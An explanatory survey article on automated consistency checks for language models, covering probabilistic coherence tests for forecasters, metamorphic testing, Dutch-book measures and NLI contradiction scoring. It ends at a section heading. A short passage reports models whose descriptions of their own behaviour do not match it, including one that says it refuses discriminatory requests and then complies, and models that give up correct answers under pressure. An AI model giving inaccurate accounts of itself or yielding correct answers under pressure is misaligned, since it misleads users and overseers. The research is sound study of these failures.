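# Automated consistency checking of AI reasoning in natural language and code

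## What a consistency check tests

A consistency check searches a set of claims for some that cannot all be true. Researchers apply such checks to language models because a contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a model summarizing a hospital incident might write "Every nurse on the night shift had a key", "Dana is a nurse who worked the night shift" and "Dana had no key". Any two of these sentences can be true together, but not all three, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the hospital.

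A consistency check looks for conflicts between propositions, the philosophical term for what sentences say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists several uses of the word, including for the thing that is true or false and for the meaning of a sentence. Consistency checking needs both. "Dana had no key" and "Dana didn't have a key" express the same proposition, while "She had no key" expresses different propositions depending on who "she" is. A checker therefore has to compare propositions even though it receives only sentences.

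"Dana had a key" is an atomic claim because it contains no "and", "or", "not", "if" or "every" to analyse. The truth of a non-atomic claim depends on parts that are joined or modified by such words, or by a word like "probably". All three night-shift sentences are non-atomic. "Dana had no key" denies an atomic claim, "Dana is a nurse who worked the night shift" joins two of them, and the sentence about every nurse makes a claim about each one. A checker can find the conflict only if it analyses the sentences down to "every" and "no". If it treated each sentence as a whole, it would have three unrelated labels, P, Q and R, which could all be true.

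Once it does, the claim about every nurse and the claim about Dana's shift together entail that Dana had a key, meaning that if both claims are true, she must have had one. This contradicts "Dana had no key", because the two can't both be true. A set of claims is logically consistent when all of them can be true together. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, a chapter of an introductory logic textbook, calls such claims "jointly possible" and gives a similar example of claims that are not: a wild animal park has at least four giraffes, every giraffe there is a Martian, and the park has no more than two Martians. Adding a sentence about the park's gorillas does not help, because extra claims never make an impossible set possible.

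A large set of claims can therefore be inconsistent because of only a few of them. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) look for a "minimal unsatisfiable subset", a group of claims that cannot all be true but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three night-shift sentences form such a group, so a checker that compares only pairs would miss the inconsistency.

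A consistency check can also test claims that come with probabilities. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. A forecast of 40 per cent would break probabilistic coherence, which requires that a single probability distribution could produce all of the model's probabilities.

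In the general rule given by Fluri and colleagues, whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, their correct answers must stand in a relation Q. If a model's answers to such inputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs no answer key, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong, just as the night-shift sentences don't show whether the mistake concerns the keys, the rota or Dana. Answers that satisfy Q can also be wrong. Changing "no key" to "a key" makes the three sentences consistent, even if Dana never worked at the hospital.

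### Three meanings of "self-consistency"

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition of "consistency". Some researchers wrote a definition to suit their own study, and others gave none. "Self-consistency" has the least settled meaning, with at least three in current use.

The best-known consistency check comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues' *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses to the same question, and took the most common final answer. They expected correct reasoning to reach the same answer more often than faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, taking the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4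 per cent. The method works only where answers come from a fixed set, so that a program can count them.

That result applies to the models available at the time. Several later studies, including *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), found a smaller effect.

With modern models, the accuracy gains from self-consistency levelled off after a few samples, and in some configurations accuracy fell at high sample counts. The expectation that wrong answers will differ from one another has also weakened. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models and drew 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples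 only add votes for it.

"Agreement" is a better name for what Wang and colleagues measured, because they compared answers to one question asked many times. A model could have perfect agreement and still make inconsistent claims if it answered "yes" forty times out of forty to each of three questions: whether every nurse on the shift had a key, whether Dana was a nurse on that shift, and whether Dana lacked a key.

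Consistency can also mean that a model's account of itself matches what it does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) calls a model self-consistent when its description of its own behaviour predicts that behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was asked how it handled requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it would not respond to them, but then complied with an instruction to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Such mismatches seem to be the norm. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, across nine evaluations. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable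 AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models were apparently drawing on a general picture of AI assistants.

Consistency here mainly means the absence of contradiction between different claims. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this "instance-level" consistency and distinguish it from "meta-level" consistency, the match between a model's self-description and its behaviour. They propose training models for both. Novikova and colleagues list several forms of consistency between claims. Negational consistency requires a model that accepts "Dana had a key" to reject "Dana had no key". Symmetric consistency requires the same verdict when two texts swap places, if their order should not matter. Transitive consistency requires a model to accept that X entails Z if it accepts that X entails Y and Y entails Z. Semantic consistency requires the same answer to two wordings of one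 question.

### How a checker works, and where it goes wrong

Every checker has to collect claims, determine how they relate, decide whether they are consistent, and convert the result into a score. Errors can occur at each stage.

A checker may collect claims by asking a model related questions or by extracting statements from text the model has already written. Both methods can gather claims that the model would not ordinarily make. Novikova and colleagues warn about sampling at a high "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. The model then produces wordings it would not normally produce, and measured inconsistency rises for reasons that have little to do with ordinary use.

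Next the checker has to work out which claims bear on each other. If "Dana had no key" comes from a report on Tuesday's shift and the other two sentences describe Monday's, they do not conflict, but a checker that overlooks the dates will report that they do. Rules that look exact can also produce false reports of conflict. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on the rule that its evaluation of a position should hold steady after it plays its own recommended move. They do not count small discrepancies as failures, because they accept that the evaluation can legitimately change a little as the game nears its end and uncertainty shrinks.

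Once the relations between claims are in place, the checker must decide whether all the claims can be true together. Many systems use a language model for this. He and colleagues treat such a judge as noisy, since its verdicts can vary from run to run, change with the format of the prompt and get worse as more claims interact. Their worst case resembles a row of switches. Each claim states that a switch has either the same setting as the one before it or the opposite setting, and a final claim states that the last switch matches the first. The set is consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any single claim from "same" to "opposite" therefore reverses the correct verdict, so a judge that loses track of one claim out of fifty can do no better than guess.

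The failure rate in a consistency check can depend heavily on how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 pawnless chess positions, which should leave the evaluation unchanged, and measured how much Leela's evaluation changed on a scale from −1 to 1. It changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent.

If a score counts only contradictions, a model can also do well by making few definite claims, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge in *Position*. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by tracking the share of "unknown" answers. That share stayed between 17 and 19 per cent while the paper's checking procedure raised the consistency score for whole sets of answers by 0.30 to 0.35, so evasion does not explain the gain.

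### Soundness and completeness

A checker looks for violations, which are groups of outputs that break a consistency rule. It is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it finds every violation. These two properties describe how far to trust its reports. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that never reports anything is sound and one that flags every group of outputs is complete.

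The SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the terms in the same way for tools that analyse source code. It adds that soundness matters in practice because users who get too many false alarms start to ignore the tool.

Readers from program verification may know "sound" and "complete" with their meanings swapped. *From Soundiness to Soundness*, a 2016 talk by Smaragdakis, traces the confusion to differences in what tools claim. An analysis is sound when its claim implies the truth. A bug detector's claim is "this is a bug", so soundness means no false alarms. A verifier's claim is "there are no bugs", so soundness means it misses no bugs, and a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. A consistency checker that lists violations is like a bug detector, while a tool that certifies reasoning as free of contradiction is like a verifier, so the two words swap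 meanings between them.

Fluri and colleagues deliberately favour soundness over completeness, using mainly rules that hold without exception and accepting that they will find fewer faults. The number they found also depended on the search method, with up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling of chess positions with an algorithm that searched for failures. A low count of violations may thus reflect a weak search as much as a reliable model. Even a complete checker would miss false claims that are consistent with one another.

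### Origins in software testing

The idea is older than language models. Software testers often lack a "test oracle", a way to tell whether a program's output is right. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing programs without one by running a program again on a related input and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be.

Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. Checking that a route is the shortest is hard on any network of realistic size. But the shortest route from x to y must be as long as the shortest route from y to x, and if the route passes through a point v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the same total. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in one line of such a program, which then returned a distance of 34 for one journey. Nobody could judge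 that figure by eye on a large network, but comparing it with the distances for the return journey and for the journey in two legs exposes the fault. The reversal test doesn't work on a network with one-way links, where the two distances can correctly differ, so whoever writes the test has to know whether the network has any.

Fluri and colleagues describe their checks on AI models as metamorphic testing. Establishing which rules the outputs should follow is much harder for language than for programs. The rule about return journeys follows from the definition of a network, but sentences have no such definition, so someone or something has to work out what they commit their author to.

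Researchers can check consistency in four ways. They can ask a model related questions whose answers must obey a known rule. They can compare statements in ordinary language, often with a second model trained for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They can translate claims into a formal language and pass them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Finally, they can compare programs with descriptions of what those programs should do.

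Supporters and critics of consistency checks disagree about whether a translation into logic can stay faithful to a complex claim, meaning true in the same circumstances as the original. They also disagree about whether consistent answers are more likely to be correct, whether checking the steps a model writes before its answer measures the quality of its reasoning, and whether a consistency score is still informative once developers have trained a model to raise it.

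## The case for comparing answers to related questions

Fluri and colleagues give a short proof that justifies asking a model related questions. If correct answers must satisfy relation Q whenever the inputs satisfy relation P, then a model whose answers violate Q on such inputs has given at least one wrong answer. A person can use this test without knowing the correct answers, but must be able to see that P holds for the inputs and that Q fails for the outputs. One counterexample is enough to show that a model breaks a rule, whereas proving that it never does is usually too hard.

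Whether or not an event happens, the outcome cannot show that a 60 per cent forecast was wrong. But if a model gives 60 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, whatever the true probability is, because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

The proof is only as reliable as the rule "if P, then Q". Such a rule is most reliable when it follows from human-made definitions, as in chess.

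### An early test on chess

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, the chess program described above. People can't judge whether the program's evaluation of a single position is right, although they can see whether it wins games. Leela gives each position a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the researchers compared these numbers across positions that should have the same value.

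The researchers used four checks. When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation. Playing the move Leela recommends should not change it either, apart from the small drift already mentioned. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups should leave the evaluation unchanged for the player to move. Rotating or mirroring the board should also leave it unchanged, provided neither side can castle and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. The researchers generated positions for this last check and ran each of the others on 400,000 positions from a database of real games.

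| Check | Evaluation changed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. Once Black had played it, the estimate fell to zero. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

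The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest discrepancies. With Leela on a stronger setting, discrepancies above 0.5 occurred in 0.05 per cent of randomly sampled positions and in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of positions across three runs of the search. Discrepancies above 0.05 fell from 15 per cent with random sampling to about 9 per cent with the search. The search was good at finding serious faults, but its failure rates are a poor guide to how often the program errs in ordinary play.

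Fluri and colleagues also tried the method on language models, where the rules are less certain. They asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite. The two added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent in 10.9 per cent of cases, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. Failures on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, fell much less, from 68.6 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 58.8 per cent with GPT-4. Random variation explained little of this kind of inconsistency, since asking an identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as rewording it.

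### Ten checks for forecasters

Forecasting suits this approach because nobody can check a forecast about 2028 against the outcome until then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds an automated test from ten rules of probability. In the table, F(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to P. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke each rule by more than a set tolerance, with one column for questions from forecasting websites and one for questions written from news articles.

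| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P entails Q | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 65% | 57% |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
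| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 47% | 45% |

Several rules are needed because a bad forecaster can satisfy some of them. One that answers 50 per cent to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, but it fails Cond, since half of a half is a quarter, not a half. The failure rates also don't rank the rules by difficulty. Consequence only requires two numbers to be in the right order, which random answers would achieve half the time, while Negation requires two numbers to add up to exactly 100 per cent.

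Paleka and colleagues took 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write others from news articles. Each question has a title, a closing date and detailed criteria for deciding later whether the answer was yes. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, turning P into "not P", or P and Q into "both P and Q", while a program worked out their closing dates.

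Combining questions at random would have produced absurd ones, such as how much SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40 per cent. For each rule, a language model scored 2,000 combinations by how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring. A model then rejected any group that lacked the intended relation, for instance because the criteria for "not P" were not the opposite of those for P. The forecaster being tested received each question separately.

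### Measuring how far forecasts conflict

A forecaster that answers 48 per cent on one day and 50 per cent on the next is not badly flawed, so a useful test has to measure the size of a violation. The obvious measure for Negation, the distance between the total and 1, understates some violations. Forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for "not P" miss 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair conflicts far more. A probability of 0.89 for P means odds of about 8 to 1 on P, while 0.01 for "not P" means odds of 99 to 1 on P.

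Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the prices conflict, a trader can profit whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage. The largest profit the trader can guarantee measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

The calculation needs a rule for payments. In this market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from a to p earns log p − log a if the claim proves true, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it proves false. Suppose the forecaster gives a to P and b to "not P". The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. Adding the earnings on both claims gives:

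- if P is true, 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)]
- if P is false, 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b]

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

p / (1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b]

and putting that value of p back into either line gives the violation:

V = −2 log( √[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b] )

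When a and b add up to 1, the bracket equals 1 and the violation V is zero. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the bracket is √0.20 + √0.30, or about 0.995, and V is about 0.010. For 0.9 and 0.3, it is √0.63 + √0.03, or about 0.967, and V is about 0.067. The second pair exceeds a total of 1 by twice as much as the first, but its V is more than six times as large. Part of the difference comes from the extreme forecast of 0.9, since forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 also add up to 1.2 but give a V of only 0.041. For the two pairs that the simple measure scores equally, V is 0.010 and 0.057.

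Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving the two main American parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning the presidency produces a violation of about that size. The Paraphrase and Cond checks have similar formulas, and a program calculates the violation numerically for the other seven checks.

Their second measure, which they call frequentist, treats small conflicts as noise. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often an event occurred. Its estimate of a probability p would vary by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/400. For Negation, the measure divides the gap between the total and 1 by the spread that such chance variation would produce:

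v = |a + b − 1| / √[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001]

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. The researchers report a failure when v exceeds 0.129, a threshold at which an honest simulator would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.365 and also fail.

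The percentages in the table use the arbitrage measure. The frequentist measure gave o1-mini similar rates for Negation (61 and 56 per cent) and somewhat higher rates for several of the more complex rules. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate, but this correlation alone does not make consistency a test of correctness.

Newer models still break these rules, though less evenly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025 that they gave access to news searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to being off by about 22 percentage points every time. For questions that split the possibilities into three or more outcomes, the equivalent figure was 47 points.

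*OptimismBench* (2026), by contrast, found that five recent models rarely rated "A and B" as likelier than A. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, and the worst of the five did so in 10 per cent of cases. Yet in comparisons where a larger dose should have moved the forecast in a known direction, all five put the probabilities in the wrong order 28 to 33 per cent of the time. The conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" cannot be likelier than A, is a famous textbook example, so the models may have learned it as a puzzle without learning to keep their probabilities consistent in general.

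A model can also become more consistent on one rule while becoming less consistent on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' ten checks to a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast. Arbitrage violations of the And rule fell by 75 per cent, but consistency under negation declined.

### Dutch books and global coherence

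Checks on two, three or four questions at a time can miss a conflict that involves more questions. Suppose the night shift had only one key, and a model gives Dana, Eli and Farah each a 50 per cent chance of having had it. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, since they add up to 100 per cent, but all three add up to 150 per cent, which is impossible.

Bruno de Finetti published a theorem in 1937 that a set of probabilities, of any size, is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If the probabilities come from a single distribution, every bet priced at them has an expected profit of zero, so no combination can win in every outcome. If no distribution fits them, a winning combination exists. For example, a trader can use the three forecasts about the key as prices and sell a third of a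 bet on each nurse. The trader collects half a unit and pays out at most a third, for a certain profit of about 0.167.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. They list every outcome that the questions can distinguish, cap the trader's total stake at one unit, and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. This profit is also the smallest number for which the whole set can be made coherent by moving each forecast by at most that number. In the example of the key, lowering each forecast by 0.167 brings the total to 1.

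Their questions were about share prices. A model saw 60 days of a company's daily returns, usually without the company's name, and estimated the probability that the next day's return would be in a given range. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one. The first two add up to 0.7833, so if bets were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy a third of a bet on each range, sell a third of a bet on the combined range, and make a certain profit of 0.011.

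Paleka and colleagues also measure a guaranteed profit, but only against rules chosen in advance. The global measure covers every consequence of the laws of probability for the questions asked, but it requires the exact logical relations among all the events. The number of outcomes also grows quickly. For example, four ranges over four days give 256 outcomes. Its scores are also hard to compare between sets of questions, because adding a question can raise the score but never lower it.

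Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models 14 questions about each of 100 company-date pairs, using a fresh session for each question. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, so making its answers coherent would typically require moving at least one forecast by about 20 percentage points. The fifteen included much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so coherence does not simply follow general ability. The ranking is based on a single kind of question and might differ for others.

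Questions that joined several events produced the most incoherence. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about two companies together, as well as about each separately, raised its incoherence score by 0.0024. Adding questions can raise this score but never lower it, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Incoherence was higher in sets where the joint events together made up exactly one of the single events, and this effect was about twice as large for questions linking two days as for questions linking two companies.

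Small changes to the prompt mattered even more. Some irrelevant remarks from the user increased incoherence about tenfold. The most damaging were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent and a statement of optimism, but even mentioning that morning's coffee had a measurable effect. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. A tester who asks related questions together may therefore miss conflicts that would appear if they were asked separately. Chance variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of answers were identical in all five repetitions.

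### Relations between yes-or-no answers

Similar tests work without probabilities. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to compare every pair of items in a set, for example by which came earlier, and drew an arrow for each answer. If the arrows form a loop, the model has placed an item before itself. The score is the share of arrows that conflict with an order fitted to the answers. It ranged from 1 to 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of dates, and exceeded 50 per cent for several smaller models on at least one set. The rule is unusually secure, because nothing can be earlier than itself. But finding the order with the fewest conflicting arrows is computationally hard, so the scores are upper limits on the smallest possible share.

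*LogiConBench*, prepared for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests whether a model can recognise consistency in statements it did not write. A program starts with a claim p, builds others from it, such as "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", and records which claims entail or contradict which others. It then selects two to five of these claims and works out which combinations of true and false are possible. Finally, it turns the formulas into English sentences with random vocabulary, so knowledge of the world gives little help in judging them.

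The researchers tested fourteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In one task, a model saw the statements, each labelled true or false, and had to decide whether the labels conflicted. The best models were right in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. In another task, models had to list every combination of labels without a conflict. GPT-5 did best, but even with worked examples it produced a complete and correct list only 34 per cent of the time. Part of the difficulty was that models sometimes repeated combinations or used the wrong format. The gap still matters for anyone who wants to use a language model as the checker, because spotting a conflict in one set of labels is much easier than working out every combination that the statements allow.

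Averages can also hide a model's tendency to give the same answer almost every time. With five statements per set and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost every set consistent, so it was right about 95 per cent of the consistent sets but only 2 per cent of the inconsistent ones.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, examine a model's next-word probabilities instead of its answers. They state the desired relations as logical constraints. For example, if "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "A golden retriever is a …", then "mammal" should be too. They rescale each next-word probability to estimate how likely the word is to be acceptable, then calculate the probability that the whole constraint holds. Because some constraints are easy to satisfy by luck, a model passes only if it does better than coin-flipping. Coin-flipping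 would satisfy an "if … then" constraint 75 per cent of the time, since the constraint fails in only one of the four combinations of true and false.

They applied five such constraints to twelve models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Every model did badly on negation, passing 16 to 23 per cent of cases. On two constraints, larger models generally did worse. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 270 million parameters to 12 billion, its pass rate fell from 80 to 45 per cent on simple implications like the one about dogs and mammals. On transitivity, which chains two such steps, it fell from 81 to 40 per cent. The Llama and Qwen models showed the same broad trend.

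Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not show that larger models reason worse. The smallest Gemma model tended to give the broader word a higher probability than the specific one, and the larger models did the reverse. People probably complete that sentence with "dog" more often than "mammal", so a model that has learned how people write may fail the test even if it has also learned that dogs are mammals. The rescaling is meant to separate what is acceptable from what is likely, but it may not do so fully. The result is better evidence about next-word probabilities than about a model's answers to direct questions.

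### When the questions are not related as intended

Critics can accept the proof and still reject a particular result, because breaking Q shows nothing if the inputs do not really stand in relation P. Ordinary language makes it easy to misjudge whether they do. Fluri and colleagues treat two questions about Cavendish bananas as equivalent, although one asks whether their share of exports will fall below half "by 2035" and the other asks about "before 2035". A strict reader could answer them differently. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but accept that they may have missed some faulty ones.

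Automatic checking can also fail because of how questions are worded. In one sample question from Paleka and colleagues' paper, the title refers to SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed criteria accept a landing up to the end of 2030. Another, about a Russian Moon mission, resolves to "no" if the outcome is unclear. If its negation contained the same clause, both questions could resolve to "no", and a good forecaster would be right to give them "yes" probabilities that total less than 100 per cent. The verification step is meant to catch such cases, but it relies on a language model to interpret the same sentences that misled the model that generated the questions.

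Some tests count factual errors as inconsistencies. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) form the "negation" of a true statement by replacing one of its names. The opposite of "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam" becomes the claim that a village in Iran is its capital. A model that rejects both claims is wrong about Hanoi, but it has not contradicted itself, because both claims could be false. The test can count this as an inconsistency only because the researchers already know which claim is true, so it loses the main advantage of a consistency check, which is that it can be run without knowing the right answer.

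The best estimate of how often such checks raise false alarms comes from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 rules from earlier research, such as the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the answer, and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them. When they examined 937 reported violations by hand, only about 60 per cent were real. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to alter a text without changing its meaning, and using a language model to make the alterations did not remove the problem. Some rules were much more reliable than others, so testers can reduce false alarms by choosing the more reliable ones.

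Language models can now propose the rules as well as the questions. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such rules can sound plausible but be logically invalid, and recommends testing each one against specifications and known facts about the subject before using it.

The objection is much weaker against Andrews and Sarkar, whose events are ranges of numbers. The range for "either one" is the ranges for a small fall and a small rise added together, however the questions are worded. Treating a user's optimism as a kind of evidence doesn't explain away the effect of the irrelevant remarks either. The same remark accompanied all 14 questions, so it could justify different forecasts but not incoherent ones.

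Even questions generated from formulas need checking. LogiConBench works out which combinations of true and false are possible by applying rules to linked pairs of formulas, which can miss a conflict among three. For example, if "p and q" and "p and r" are both true, then "p and q and r" must be true. But if the longest formula is linked only to "p and q", and both shorter formulas are linked to p, no linked pair rules out calling the longest one false and the shorter ones true. The benchmark may therefore label some inconsistent sets as consistent. On sets of five statements, GPT-5 agreed with 97 per cent of the "inconsistent" labels but only 78 per cent of the "consistent" ones. Mislabelled sets would produce that pattern, but so would a model that reports contradictions too readily. A solver could identify any wrong labels by checking each set of formulas as a whole.

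## The case for comparing statements in ordinary language

Most text that a language model writes is not a set of answers to matched questions. Someone checking a model's summary of a hospital incident for contradictions, for example, has no rule of probability to apply to its sentences. The most direct check is to give the sentences, unchanged, to a second model that compares their meanings.

The strongest argument for comparing statements in ordinary language is that a trained model can use facts that nobody wrote down. Suppose one sentence puts Dana on the night shift in Leeds and another puts her in Lisbon for the whole of that night. A reader sees the conflict immediately. If the sentences were translated into formulas, a checker would find no conflict until somebody added the rule that nobody can be in two cities at once, and nobody can list every such rule in advance. *Deductive Verification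 of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument. Its example asks how many apples someone eats in November at four a day. The problem does not mention that November has 30 days, but a language model checking the solution can use that fact to reject a step that gives November 29. The paper also argues that program code cannot express much ordinary reasoning, including "for all", "likely" and moral judgement. The point about "for all" is weaker against translation into formal logic, which has a symbol for it.

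A model can also take account of context. "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). A system that translates text into a formula for a solver cannot resolve an ambiguity after the translation, according to *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025). Comparing statements in ordinary language also works on any text, because nobody has to prepare the statements first.

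Background knowledge can mislead a checker too. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, a hundred times per pair. One pair was "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat". These claims could both be true, but GPT-3.5 sometimes rated them 0 on the grounds that a flat earth contradicts science, mistaking a false claim for a contradictory one. GPT-4 showed no sign of this error.

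### Judging one pair at a time

A model trained for natural-language inference (NLI) gives each pair of texts three scores, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Such models are small by current standards and cheap to run, but their reliability depends partly on how a system uses the three scores. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, ignore the neutral score and calculate

P(contradiction) = exp(C) / [exp(C) + exp(E)]

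where C and E are the scores for contradiction and entailment. Suppose two unrelated sentences score 5 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and −1 for entailment. With all three labels in the calculation, the probability of contradiction is about 2 per cent. Without the neutral score, it is 88 per cent. The shortcut is safer when both texts describe the same thing, but it would produce many false alarms in a long document whose sentences are mostly unrelated.

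Researchers still use NLI models to compare pairs of statements. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, ask a model to explain a claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. An NLI model then scores the contradiction between each explanation in one group and each in the other. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the capital names Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations agree. The researchers combine this score with the probability the model gives to its verdict, and look for outside evidence when agreement or this probability is low. On one set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 23.5 points on average. The combined measure reduced that gap to 12.9 points.

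However, the contradiction score depends partly on whether the model rejects false assumptions. A model that follows its instructions and argues well for each assumption will contradict itself regardless of its knowledge.

### Comparing an answer with other samples

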